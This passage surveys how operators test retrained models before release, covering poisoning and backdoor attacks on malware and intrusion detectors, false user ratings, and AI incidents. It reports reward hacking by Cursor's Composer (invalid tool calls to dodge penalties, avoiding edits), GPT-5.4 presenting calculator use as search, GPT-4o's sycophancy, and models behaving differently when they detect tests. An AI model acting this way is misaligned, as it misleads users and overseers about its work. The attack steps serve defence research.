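Tusar and Sazid (2026), in *When Does Trust Help?*, examined defences that score each client's model using a small set of trusted data on the server. They did not test BaFFLe, but their results bear on how well clean data can reveal a backdoor. They trained network intrusion detectors with ten clients, two of them malicious, and repeated each experiment six times. The backdoor made the detector label attack traffic as harmless when certain features were shifted by a set amount.

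With a large shift, the defences gave no real protection on two of the three datasets. On one, the backdoor worked 95% of the time without a defence and 93% to 97% with one. On the other, it worked 33% of the time without a defence and nearly always with one. Tusar and Sazid attribute the 33% to a weaker classifier, not to resistance to the attack. On the third dataset, the defences lowered the backdoor's success rate from nearly 100% to between 40% and 59%.

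The defences did better against small shifts. At the smallest size tested, the backdoor succeeded 40% of the time without a defence, 23% with an established method called FLTrust, and 10% with Tusar and Sazid's own method, RepGuard. The defences may therefore force attackers to use larger shifts, which are easier to detect. But once the shift was four times the smallest size, the backdoor worked almost every time, with or without a defence.

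In a separate experiment with a medium-sized shift, the backdoor succeeded 49% of the time against RepGuard alone. This fell to 12% when the server also tested each client's model on examples containing the attacker's exact pattern. Tusar and Sazid conclude that earlier reports of near-zero backdoor success rates against this kind of defence depended on knowing the pattern. A real operator would know it only if the attacker reused a backdoor that someone had already discovered.

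## Intrusion and malware detectors: separating benign drift from attack

BaFFLe's voters reject a model if its errors change in an unusual way. But malware and network intrusion detectors often need to change in unusual ways, because the software and traffic they check drift over time. This drift is benign as long as nobody is poisoning the training data. Even most new malware counts as benign drift, because its writers usually want to evade the current detector, not corrupt the next one. An acceptance test should accept updates that learn from benign drift and reject poisoned ones, but the two can look alike on a holdout set.

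### How fast a detector goes out of date

According to *Trident* (2026), malware authors often submit early versions of their code to public services such as VirusTotal, which scans a file with many antivirus products, and modify it until no product flags it. Harmless software also changes as developers adopt new tools and operating systems gain new functions.

Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, measured the resulting decay on about a million Android apps. They trained four standard detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014 and never updated them. The table shows the results for the detector that did best on apps from the training period.

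| Period of the test apps | Malware missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

False alarms became rarer while the detector was failing. An operator who tracked only false alarms, as in Kloft and Laskov's safeguard, would have thought the detector was improving. The figures vary widely from year to year, and Android may be an extreme case. *TESSERACT* (2024), which compares ways to slow this decay, left out Windows programs and PDF files because drift affects them less.

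### Rejecting an update the detector needs

An acceptance test can accept a harmful update or reject a needed one, as RONI may do with new kinds of spam. An old holdout set makes the test more likely to reject needed updates, because it contains only the kinds of data that the deployed model has already learned.

Suppose the deployed model is 95% accurate on old kinds of file and 60% accurate on new ones, while the candidate is 93% and 85% accurate. On a holdout set of only the old kinds, the candidate is 2 points worse and fails a test with a tolerance of 1 point. But if 30% of the files users now receive are new kinds, the candidate would be 90.6% accurate on all the files they receive, compared with 84.5% for the deployed model. Rejecting the candidate leaves accuracy 6.1 points lower until a later update passes, and later candidates will probably fail for the same reason.

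A few recent examples in the holdout set can change the test result. If 4% of the examples were of the new kinds, the measured loss would be 0.92 points and the candidate would pass.

### A test of retrained intrusion detectors

Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion*, studied when a retrained intrusion detector should replace the deployed one. They used three public collections of network traffic (CICIDS2017, UNSW-NB15 and ToN-IoT). In their simulations, new traffic gradually replaced old traffic over 100 time windows, each with 128 flows (records of network connections). They ran each setup 30 times.

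1. A drift detector compares recent traffic with earlier traffic. After three alarms in a row, the system trains a candidate on labelled examples of current traffic.
2. The candidate and the deployed model classify 32 other labelled flows, half of them attacks.
3. The basic test accepts the candidate if its balanced accuracy is at least as high as the deployed model's. A strict version also rejects ties.
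4. After a rejection, the system can propose another candidate later.

Balanced accuracy is the average of attack recall (the share of attacks detected) and the share of harmless traffic that raises no alarm.

The study compared nine update policies with never updating. Besides the two tests, the policies included deploying every candidate, estimating each model's accuracy from its own confidence (by two methods, ATC and DoC), combining models in an ensemble, and retraining on a mixture of old and new data. The remaining two policies used DDM and ADWIN, which are standard methods for monitoring error, to decide when to retrain.

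Fernández-Barrios and colleagues assume that nobody manipulates the training data, the drift alarms or the test examples, and they do not claim that any of these policies defends against poisoning. In an early experiment, the test still avoided harmful updates after they randomly flipped up to 40% of its labels. This is weak evidence about poisoning, because an attacker would choose which labels to flip.

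### How the comparison can mislead

Whether updating seemed to help depended heavily on how the researchers built the candidates. In their original setup, they scaled and compressed every candidate's data with settings fitted to the deployed model's training data. They also trained each candidate on 512 flows per class, compared with 2,000 for the deployed model. The table shows the percentage-point change in balanced accuracy from deploying every candidate, relative to never updating.

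| Preprocessing | Flows per class | Traffic | CICIDS2017 | UNSW-NB15 | ToN-IoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed model's | 512 | Changing | +6.31 | +1.39 | −4.95 |
| Candidate's own | 512 | Changing | +7.21 | +2.55 | +1.03 |
| Candidate's own | 512 | Unchanged | −1.70 | −0.65 | −0.24 |
| Candidate's own | 2,000 | Unchanged | +0.19 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Candidate's own | 2,000 | Changing | +7.10 | +3.90 | +1.06 |

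On ToN-IoT, deploying every candidate was beneficial when each had its own preprocessing, and the basic test added only 0.64 points. Without separate preprocessing (the first row), updating looked harmful and the test seemed to help much more, ending 5.56 points above deploying everything.

Training size had a similar effect. When traffic did not change, candidates trained on 512 flows per class performed worse than the deployed model, and the strict test recovered most of the loss. With 2,000 flows per class, candidates lost almost nothing, and neither test brought a significant gain. An operator who sees candidates fail should therefore check for a small training batch or mismatched preprocessing before suspecting an attack.

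An average can also hide which errors changed. In the simulations with changing traffic, the larger training sets mostly reduced false alarms:

| Dataset | Attacks detected, 512 flows | 2,000 flows | False alarms, 512 flows | 2,000 flows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS2017 | 89.8% | 90.1% | 5.4% | 4.7% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 97.9% | 97.5% | 31.2% | 27.5% |
| ToN-IoT | 97.2% | 97.3% | 28.4% | 27.8% |

The false-alarm rates on the last two datasets are far too high for real use, as the study acknowledges. In one setup on UNSW-NB15 with unchanged traffic, the strict test raised balanced accuracy by 0.51 points compared with deploying every update, but lowered attack recall by about 1 point. An operator who cares most about missed attacks might prefer no test in that setup.

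Duplicate records may also have distorted the results. In UNSW-NB15, 36% of the records had the same features as another record, so identical examples could appear in both training and evaluation. After the researchers assigned all copies of a record to the same role, such as training or evaluation, the measured benefit of larger training sets on ToN-IoT fell from 1.00 to 0.38 points. The two figures come from different simulation runs, so duplicates may not explain the whole difference.

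The best policy also depended on the candidates, and none was best throughout. With small training sets and unchanged traffic, every policy that needed no new labels did better than deploying every candidate, but most of these advantages disappeared with larger sets. At its default settings, ADWIN hardly ever triggered retraining, so it missed nearly all the benefit of updating.

The drift detector's score also did not predict whether an update would help. Over 250 alarms in the original setup, the score had almost no correlation with the change in accuracy that followed. The deployed model's recent accuracy predicted that change much better, with a correlation of about −0.7, because a model that was already doing badly had more to gain. A drift alarm indicates that the data has changed, but the cause could be a new kind of traffic or poisoning.

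### The cost of caution on real timelines

Fernández-Barrios and colleagues also replayed traffic in its original order 13 times. Deploying every candidate never did worse than keeping the original model. The table shows four of the replays. The last column gives results for a cautious test that scores each class separately and accepts a candidate only with statistical evidence that it is better. The test limits the chance of wrongly accepting any candidate over the whole deployment, if certain assumptions about the test examples hold.

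| Replay | Balanced accuracy without updates | Deploy everything | Basic test | Strict test | Cautious test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS2017, Tuesday to later days | 59.0% | +14.8 | +11.5 | +11.5 | +0.2 |
| CICIDS2017, Wednesday to Friday | 51.8% | +35.3 | +27.6 | +28.8 | +0.9 |
| UNSW-NB15, trained on first 20% | 82.9% | +8.4 | +9.9 | +11.1 | +10.8 |
| UNSW-NB15, trained on first 40% | 84.2% | +7.6 | +8.4 | +9.0 | +6.9 |

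In the CICIDS2017 replays, the original detector performed little better than guessing once unfamiliar attacks appeared. The basic and strict tests prevented about a fifth of the possible recovery, and the cautious test prevented nearly all of it because it accepted at most one update per replay. Outdated test examples are the explanation that best fits the losses under the basic and strict tests. On UNSW-NB15, where the original detector still worked fairly well, testing seemed to help, though the study did not check whether these differences were statistically significant.

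Requiring less evidence for an update when the deployed model is clearly failing therefore seems sensible, but a poisoner could exploit this. If the deployed model has fallen to 52% and clean data would produce a candidate at 87%, a poisoned candidate at 75% would still look like a large improvement.

### Poisoning a system that retrains on unusual files

Since analysts cannot label every new file, many proposed malware detectors ask them to label only the files that differ most from the training data, then retrain on those. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, tested backdoor attacks on such a system, using Windows and Android software. A neural network classified the files, and a drift detector, either CADE or Transcendent, ranked them by how unusual they were. Analysts could inspect the 500 most unusual files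 from a month's 6,212 Windows files or 4,103 Android files.

1. The attacker knows 10% of the original training files and uses them to train substitute models.
2. With these models, the attacker designs a trigger, a set of added features that makes malware look harmless. The attacker can add features to a file but not remove any, because removing them could break the program.
3. The attacker adds the trigger to harmless files and uploads them where the operator collects training data. Analysts correctly label them harmless.
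4. The operator adds the most unusual of these files to the training set and retrains both the classifier and the drift detector.
5. The attacker adds the trigger to malware. The attack succeeds if the classifier labels the malware harmless and the drift detector does not rank it among the 500 most unusual files.

Even before any poisoning, the classifier labelled as harmless all malware that carried the largest trigger. It did the same after as few as 100 poisoned files were added to a Windows training set of more than 22,000, so this 100% rate greatly overstates the effect of poisoning. The table compares the classifier's errors before and after retraining on poisoned files, for malware carrying triggers designed with a substitute classifier.

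| Software and size of trigger | Labelled harmless before poisoning | After poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Windows, limit of 0.25 | 77.7% | 85.5% |
| Windows, limit of 0.5 | 97.6% | 99.9% |
| Windows, limit of 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Android, up to 50 features | 72.1% | 87.8% |
| Android, up to 200 features | 98.3% | 99.9% |

The Windows limits apply after scaling each feature from 0 to 1. The operator added 1,000 poisoned Windows files or 4,000 poisoned Android files. Poisoning increased success most for the smallest Android trigger. But with one of the other substitute models, it reduced the success of the smallest Windows trigger from 78.5% to 73.7%.

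Fooling the drift detector as well was harder, and adding more poison sometimes made the whole attack less successful. CADE uses an autoencoder that places similar files close together, and flags files far from the centres of both classes. To reconstruct many different poisoned files, a small autoencoder has to spread them out, which can push files with the trigger away from the centre of the harmless class. In one Windows experiment, the average distance between malware with the trigger and that centre increased from 1.15 to 2.33 as the number of poisoned files rose from 100 to 1,000. With a larger autoencoder, the distance fell slightly, so an operator cannot rely on this effect.

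Retraining on the most unusual files makes it easy for an attacker to get poisoned files into the training set, since they only have to look unusual. Yang and colleagues assumed that the attacker supplied all the added files, which is close to the worst case. An operator could make that case less likely by limiting how many files come from one source and choosing some files at random. Choosing only the most unusual files also lets an attacker use up the analysts' 500 inspections on unusual but harmless files, so the analysts see less real malware.

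The study did not try an acceptance test, but an ordinary holdout set would probably not reveal the backdoor. The operator should also test the retrained drift detector, for example by checking whether it still ranks a stored set of unusual malware highly. Otherwise, a poisoned drift detector could influence which files enter the next training set.

### Refreshing the holdout set

Recent examples show what a detector now faces, but an attacker may have supplied some of them, and reliable labels take time. Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning (In) Security*, report that malware labels can take from 10 days to more than two years to become usable. In one study they cite, antivirus products took about 19 days to detect most threats.

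A fairly small share of wrong labels in the holdout set can let a bad candidate pass. Suppose a candidate is 10 points less accurate than the deployed model, but some holdout examples carry the same wrong labels that it learned from the poison. In the worst case, all of these examples count as correct for the candidate and as errors for the deployed model. With a tolerance of 1 point, the candidate then passes once these mislabelled examples make up 8.2% of the set.

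Comparing several sets of examples can help distinguish drift from poisoning. These are the typical changes in a candidate's score relative to the deployed model:

| Cause | Old trusted examples | Recent examples with provisional labels | Recent examples with independent labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign drift | Slightly worse | Better | Better |
| Poison that has also reached the holdout set | Worse | Better | Worse |
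| Crude poison in the training data only | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| Backdoor | About the same | About the same | About the same |

Without independent labels, the first two causes can be indistinguishable.

An operator can combine a trusted core of old examples with a smaller recent part. *SEED* (2026) notes that malware families often persist and reappear, so the core remains useful for checking whether a retrained model has forgotten them. If the recent part is 20% of the set, the attacker in the example above has to control 41% of that part instead of 8.2%. Scoring the two parts separately is safer still. The operator might allow a loss of 3 points on the core if the candidate improves on the recent part. This rule would accept the useful candidate from the earlier example, which lost 2 points on old files, and reject one that lost 10. The operator would also need a fixed reference for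 the core so that small losses don't add up over successive updates.

The operator can also keep examples out of the holdout set until they are, say, 30 days old. This gives labels time to settle and the operator a chance to discover that a source was malicious. *Maat* (2020), a study of VirusTotal labels, explains that verdicts on the same app change as scanners revise them and as the service adds or removes scanners. However, the test then cannot measure how well a candidate handles anything that appeared in the last 30 days.

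Delaying the training data as well would do much more harm. Ceschin and colleagues simulated late labels for an Android malware detector that learned continuously. With immediate labels, adding a drift detector helped a lot. With a delay of just one day, the version with the drift detector ADWIN lost half its precision (the share of its malware alarms that were correct), and the version without a drift detector did better overall. By the time the drift detector reacted, the labels described malware that was already out of date.

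To guard against wrong labels, analysts can label a random sample of recent data without seeing the model's predictions or the contributor's label. This is slow, and *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) estimates that reliably identifying malware families takes days to weeks of effort. Using the model's own predictions as labels takes less work but is risky. *ADAPT* (2025), which describes such a method, warns that poison could make the model reinforce its own mistakes.

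The 32 labels per test in the intrusion study take less work to obtain, but one wrong answer changes the score by about 3 points, so the test can detect a collapse in the score but not a 1-point loss. Attacks are also rare in real traffic. If 1% of flows are attacks, finding 16 for one balanced test means inspecting about 1,600 flows at random. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues found that starting with flows that had raised alerts cut the work of searching by a factor of five to eight.

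Separate tolerances for each class would have revealed the fall in attack recall on UNSW-NB15 and the missed malware that accompanied the falling false-alarm rate on Android. Pendlebury (2021), in *Machine Learning for Security in Hostile Environments*, similarly uses a different threshold for each class to decide which individual files to quarantine. However, in the intrusion study's original setup, a cautious test that divided the evidence by class kept 81% of the benefit of deploying every update, compared with 93% for one that pooled it.

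### Freezing a detector by forcing rejections

As with voting in federated learning, an attacker can use an acceptance test to stop a detector from learning. The attack doesn't need to be subtle, because the attacker wants the update to be rejected. *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks* (2021) describes one method, in which the attacker mislabels a legitimate example and changes its features until training on it raises the validation loss. If the attacker puts enough of these examples in every batch, every candidate fails the test and the deployed model stays in service indefinitely.

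Malware authors benefit when a detector stops learning. The frozen Android detector missed half of all malware within two to three years. *A Little Is Enough* (2019), a paper on attacking models that many computers train together, instead calls attacks that merely prevent a model from becoming accurate "not very interesting". It argues that the attacker gains nothing later, and that the operator will notice and can block groups of computers to find which ones cause the problem.

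An attacker can delay updates without spoiling every batch. If the operator retrains weekly and nine out of ten batches fail, the operator updates the detector only about once every ten weeks. With a smaller tolerance, the attacker needs less poison to cause a rejection. Repeated rejections may also lead the operator to relax or skip the test, which could let a subtler poisoned update through. Even if the rule stays the same, the test becomes easier to pass as the deployed model's performance declines.

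The operator should therefore investigate a long run of rejections. A first step could be to train a candidate only on recent data from trusted sources. If it passes, the problem is probably in the rest of the batch. If it also fails, the more likely causes are an outdated holdout set, too little training data or a mistake in preprocessing.

### Retraining without the suspect part

Splitting a failed batch lets the operator keep learning from the clean data. The natural way to split it is by source, as Baracaldo and colleagues do in their group test.

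1. The operator divides the batch into parts, keeping all the data from one source together.
2. For each part, the operator trains a candidate on the trusted older data plus that part.
3. The operator tests these candidates and sets aside the parts whose candidates fail.
4. The operator trains a final candidate on the older data and all the remaining parts, and deploys it only if it also passes.

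For example, suppose a batch comes from 64 sources, five of which are malicious, and the operator divides the sources at random into eight equal parts. On average, about four parts contain no malicious source, so the operator can use about half the batch immediately. Dividing the other parts again would recover more. If only one source is malicious, repeated halving finds it in six rounds.

*Dancing in the Dark* (2018) adapts RONI to models that many clients train together. At random times, the server sends every client the same version of the model and tests the updates they return to decide which clients to reject. This version is close to the current model, so it is hard for an attacker to recognise a check and behave well only during it.

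Splitting works less well when the attacker controls many sources. If 32 of the 64 sources were malicious, a part with eight sources would almost never be clean. Smaller parts also contain less poison, so each may pass while their combination does serious damage. Testing the final candidate should catch this if the holdout set can measure the damage, but the operator would then have to test other combinations, and each extra test reveals a little more about the holdout set.

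A clean part can also fail, because a candidate trained on it has less recent data to learn from. In the intrusion study, candidates trained on 512 clean flows per class lost up to 1.7 points when traffic had not changed, enough to fail a test with a 1-point tolerance. The operator can estimate this loss by training another candidate on the same amount of trusted recent data.

Quarantining the suspect data is better than deleting it. A source may fail the test because it was the first to encounter a new kind of attack, and the detector will need those examples. Once analysts have labelled a sample of them, the operator can return the good ones to training and add some of the others to a separate test set of known attacks. Later updates should not wait for this review, or an attacker could delay them all by submitting data that is slow to check.

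## Products that learn from users: what release checks catch and miss

Most of the experiments so far used public datasets or simulations. Companies whose products learn from live users publish less detail, but a few have described attacks on their models, a harmful update that reached the public, and their checks before a release.

### False spam reports at Gmail

Between late November 2017 and early 2018, spammers made at least four large attempts to poison Gmail's spam filter by reporting huge numbers of spam emails as legitimate. Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research at the time, describes these attempts in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) but does not say whether any of them worked.

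In the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, the organisation labelled the attack emails correctly, but here the attackers supplied the wrong labels themselves. A screen that examines only the content of training examples would therefore not help. *Secure Updates*, documentation from the database company KX, describes such a screen. Before a model learns from new data, the software can reject inputs that are outside the range of the original training data or more than two standard deviations from an average. The screen does not test the updated model, and it lets through mislabelled examples with ordinary values.

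Bursztein recommends three precautions:

- Limit how much of the training data can come from a small group of users or internet addresses, for example by capping the number of reports per user.
- Compare the new classifier with the previous one. The operator can run both on the same live traffic (a dark launch), give the new one to a fraction of users (an A/B test), or run it on past data (backtesting).
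- Build a "golden dataset" of known attacks and normal content that a classifier must label accurately before launch.

A cap on reports per account makes false reports more expensive. Without one, an attacker with 100 accounts can contribute a million labels by reporting 10,000 emails from each. With a cap of 20, the same number of labels takes 50,000 accounts. But Bursztein notes that such limits have created a busy black market in accounts.

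The golden dataset is a holdout set that includes known attacks, much like the one Barreno and colleagues proposed in 2006. Bursztein does not specify its size or a tolerance. As with any holdout set, its labels should not come from the users who supply the training data.

Google may have changed its methods since 2018, but current guidance from other organisations is similar. *Machine learning principles*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, advises operators to treat a retrained model as a new one, which may need tests as rigorous as those for the original release. It also suggests having a person check an update when a metric moves too far from either the original model or the previous update. This compares each update with a fixed reference as well as the deployed model. AWS's *Protect against data poisoning threats* adds that operators should check whether an update performs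 worse than earlier versions in specific areas, and keep old versions of both the training data and the models. Neither organisation recommends a particular tolerance.

### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI attributes the problem to its own training changes. Although this was not an attack, it is relevant here because a harmful change passed tests that did not measure it.

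OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains these updates. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data.

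Each change had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably made the problem worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. RONI can miss poison for a similar reason, since it tests examples one at a time. But OpenAI also tested the combined model before releasing it:

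| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing | How the model behaves in hands-on use | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide and health | Not reported |
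| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

None of the release tests tracked sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec, its description of how its models should behave, discourages it. Some expert testers had doubts about the update, but OpenAI went with the good test results and released it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that he found it concerning for the company to deploy a model whose goals differed so clearly from those the company wanted.

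The A/B test was also not fully independent of the training. One of its measures was users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had trained the model to improve. A model that had learned to please users would therefore tend to do well in the test.

A test for sycophancy needs conversations in which agreeing with the user is wrong. Suppose the deployed model endorsed a user's bad plan in 10% of 500 such conversations and the candidate did so in 20%. The 50 additional failures would be easy to notice, while maths and coding scores might not change.

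OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made it clear that something was wrong. That night, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation) to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday 28 April it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

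Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release. It committed to blocking releases based on testers' judgement, even when A/B results look good. It also planned optional early trials for some updates and said it would publish the known limitations of even minor updates.

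A later problem was stranger and less harmful. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. A reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality had accidentally favoured creature metaphors. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, and a feedback loop in training spread the metaphors to other modes.

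OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. But it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and staff noticed the habit as soon as they began testing that model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. A comparison with a fixed reference from before GPT-5.1 would show the whole increase, unlike a comparison with the previous version.

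### How false ratings could steer a model

An attacker could exploit the kind of feedback that contributed to the GPT-4o problem. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* gives a hypothetical example in which automated accounts send borderline requests to a chatbot that learns from ratings, rewarding permissive answers and penalising refusals until the chatbot answers a dangerous request. In another example, a network of bots gives five stars to a travel assistant only when it recommends a particular fraudulent seller.

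An acceptance test would detect the first attack only if its holdout set included dangerous requests, and the second only if it included bookings where the fraudulent seller is an option. The paper also suggests monitoring the ratings themselves. Warning signs include sudden bursts of positive feedback from one region, ratings that arrive at fixed intervals, and higher rewards for less safe answers. The last sign could also reveal a problem like GPT-4o's, where the ratings come from real people.

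### Cursor: new versions within hours

The code editor Cursor has trained some of its models on live use and released new versions several times a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes this for Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handled over 400 million requests a day. Cursor gets a training signal each time a user accepts or rejects a suggestion. It took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and collect data for the next training step.

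These frequent releases are part of the training method. The algorithm needs reactions to the current model's suggestions, so Cursor has to deploy each new checkpoint before it can collect the next batch of suitable data. A long delay for testing would slow training.

Jain illustrates the reward with a simplified version: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and zero for showing nothing. If users accept a suggestion with probability $p$, its expected reward is

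$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model learns to show suggestions that have more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The real reward also takes account of factors such as the suggestion's length. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Jain describes no test before each release and does not mention poisoning. The simplified reward gives a rough idea of what an attack might require. Suppose an attacker wants Tab to suggest a malicious software package that honest users would accept 10% of the time. If the attacker's accounts receive a share $f$ of these suggestions and always accept them, the expected reward is $f + 0.1(1-f) - 0.25$, which is positive once $f$ exceeds one sixth. For a rarely used programming language, one sixth could be a small number of requests. However, the attacker can only reward suggestions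 the model already makes, so the model would have to suggest the package occasionally before the attack could begin.

Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, reported that a new checkpoint could go live as often as every five hours:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from users' interactions with the current checkpoint and converts their reactions into rewards.
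2. It calculates new weights from these rewards.
3. It runs the new checkpoint on several sets of tests, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant losses.
4. If the results are good, it deploys the checkpoint.

This is an acceptance test, but Jackson and colleagues do not state a tolerance or say how many checkpoints fail, and they mention neither a fixed reference nor poisoning. At this pace, 20 small accepted losses could add up in just over four days. Cursor would also test 32 checkpoints in less than a week, which matters if it reuses the same tests.

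Jackson and colleagues report two cases of reward hacking, where a model earns a better reward without doing what its developers want. In the first, Cursor had been discarding training examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a program that reads files. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks where it was likely to fail, which spared it a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting these examples as failures.

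In the second case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Without a fix, it would have edited code far less often. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues do not say whether either problem had appeared in the tests before release.

They argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live training than in simulation, because real users notice when the model fails to help them. They say this depends on the reward capturing what users want. It also depends on the feedback coming from honest users, and the GPT-4o update suggests that even honest ratings can favour a worse model.

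When Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May 2026, it said that existing benchmarks were not very good at measuring communication style or how much effort the model puts into a task. An acceptance test based on those benchmarks could miss a decline in either.

### Running a candidate unseen

In a dark launch, the candidate model processes the same live traffic as the deployed model, but users see only the deployed model's answers. This gives the operator far more examples than a labelled holdout set does, and they reflect what users are sending now.

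Suppose false reports have taught an updated spam filter to let through a campaign that makes up 0.1% of email. A holdout set of 2,000 emails would contain about two from the campaign, too few to noticeably change the filter's score. If the old and updated filters both process a million live emails, they will disagree on about 1,000 from the campaign. Even if they also disagree on another 4,000 for harmless reasons, a random sample of 100 disagreements would include about 20 campaign emails, so analysts could find the campaign by labelling only those 100.

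Comparing chatbots is harder because two models rarely write identical answers, even when both are good. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking past conversations, removing the old model's last response, having the candidate model write a new one, and using another model to check it for unwanted behaviour. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from users who allow this use of their data, after removing identifying information.

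OpenAI estimated how often each of 20 unwanted behaviours would occur after release. Across several GPT-5 models, the median estimate was wrong by a factor of 1.5. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report that OpenAI's method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where a behaviour's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Tests on prompts that had caused problems before were right in 7 of the 13. But for GPT-5.4, the method was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same.

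Williams and colleagues' largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, which better engineering might reduce. On older data, the method would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it.

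Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that models can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behave differently in it. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it classified 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, but nearly all the examples from some traditional benchmarks.

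Models that use tools need extra care in testing, because a candidate could still delete a file or send a message even if users never see its output. For its coding agents, OpenAI had another model simulate the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original code and records of earlier tool use, an automated judge could barely distinguish the simulated sessions from real ones.

The method can still miss rare failures. OpenAI says it cannot expect to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. A backdoor would probably not appear in the sample, as with an ordinary holdout set. OpenAI does not discuss poisoning, but it recommends using the method alongside tests designed to provoke failures.

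### Trying a candidate on a few users

A trial release also measures how people respond to the candidate. In Cursor's A/B tests of Composer 1.5, 2.28% more of its edits stayed in users' code and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Neither a holdout set nor a dark launch can measure this, because users don't see the candidate's work.

Detecting a small effect requires a large trial. If 10% of conversations normally contain a dissatisfied reply, an operator needs about 160,000 conversations with each model for an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 10.3% at the usual 5% significance level. A larger trial also exposes more people to the candidate model if it is harmful. OpenAI does not say how many people tried the GPT-4o update before release, but 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users would have been five million.

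Some harms also take time to appear. OpenAI admitted that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A trial of a few hours would not measure those changes. An operator that trains on live use could let a small group try each new checkpoint and give everyone else a version that has already been in use for several days.

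RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to open-source software for this kind of training, suggests starting with users who volunteer for experiments. Volunteers know they may encounter problems, but an attacker can volunteer too. If 1,000 fake accounts join a trial with 10,000 honest volunteers, they supply about 9% of the ratings, assuming everyone rates equally often. If the operator instead picks 1% of ten million users at random, about ten of the fake accounts are likely to be among the 100,000 users chosen.
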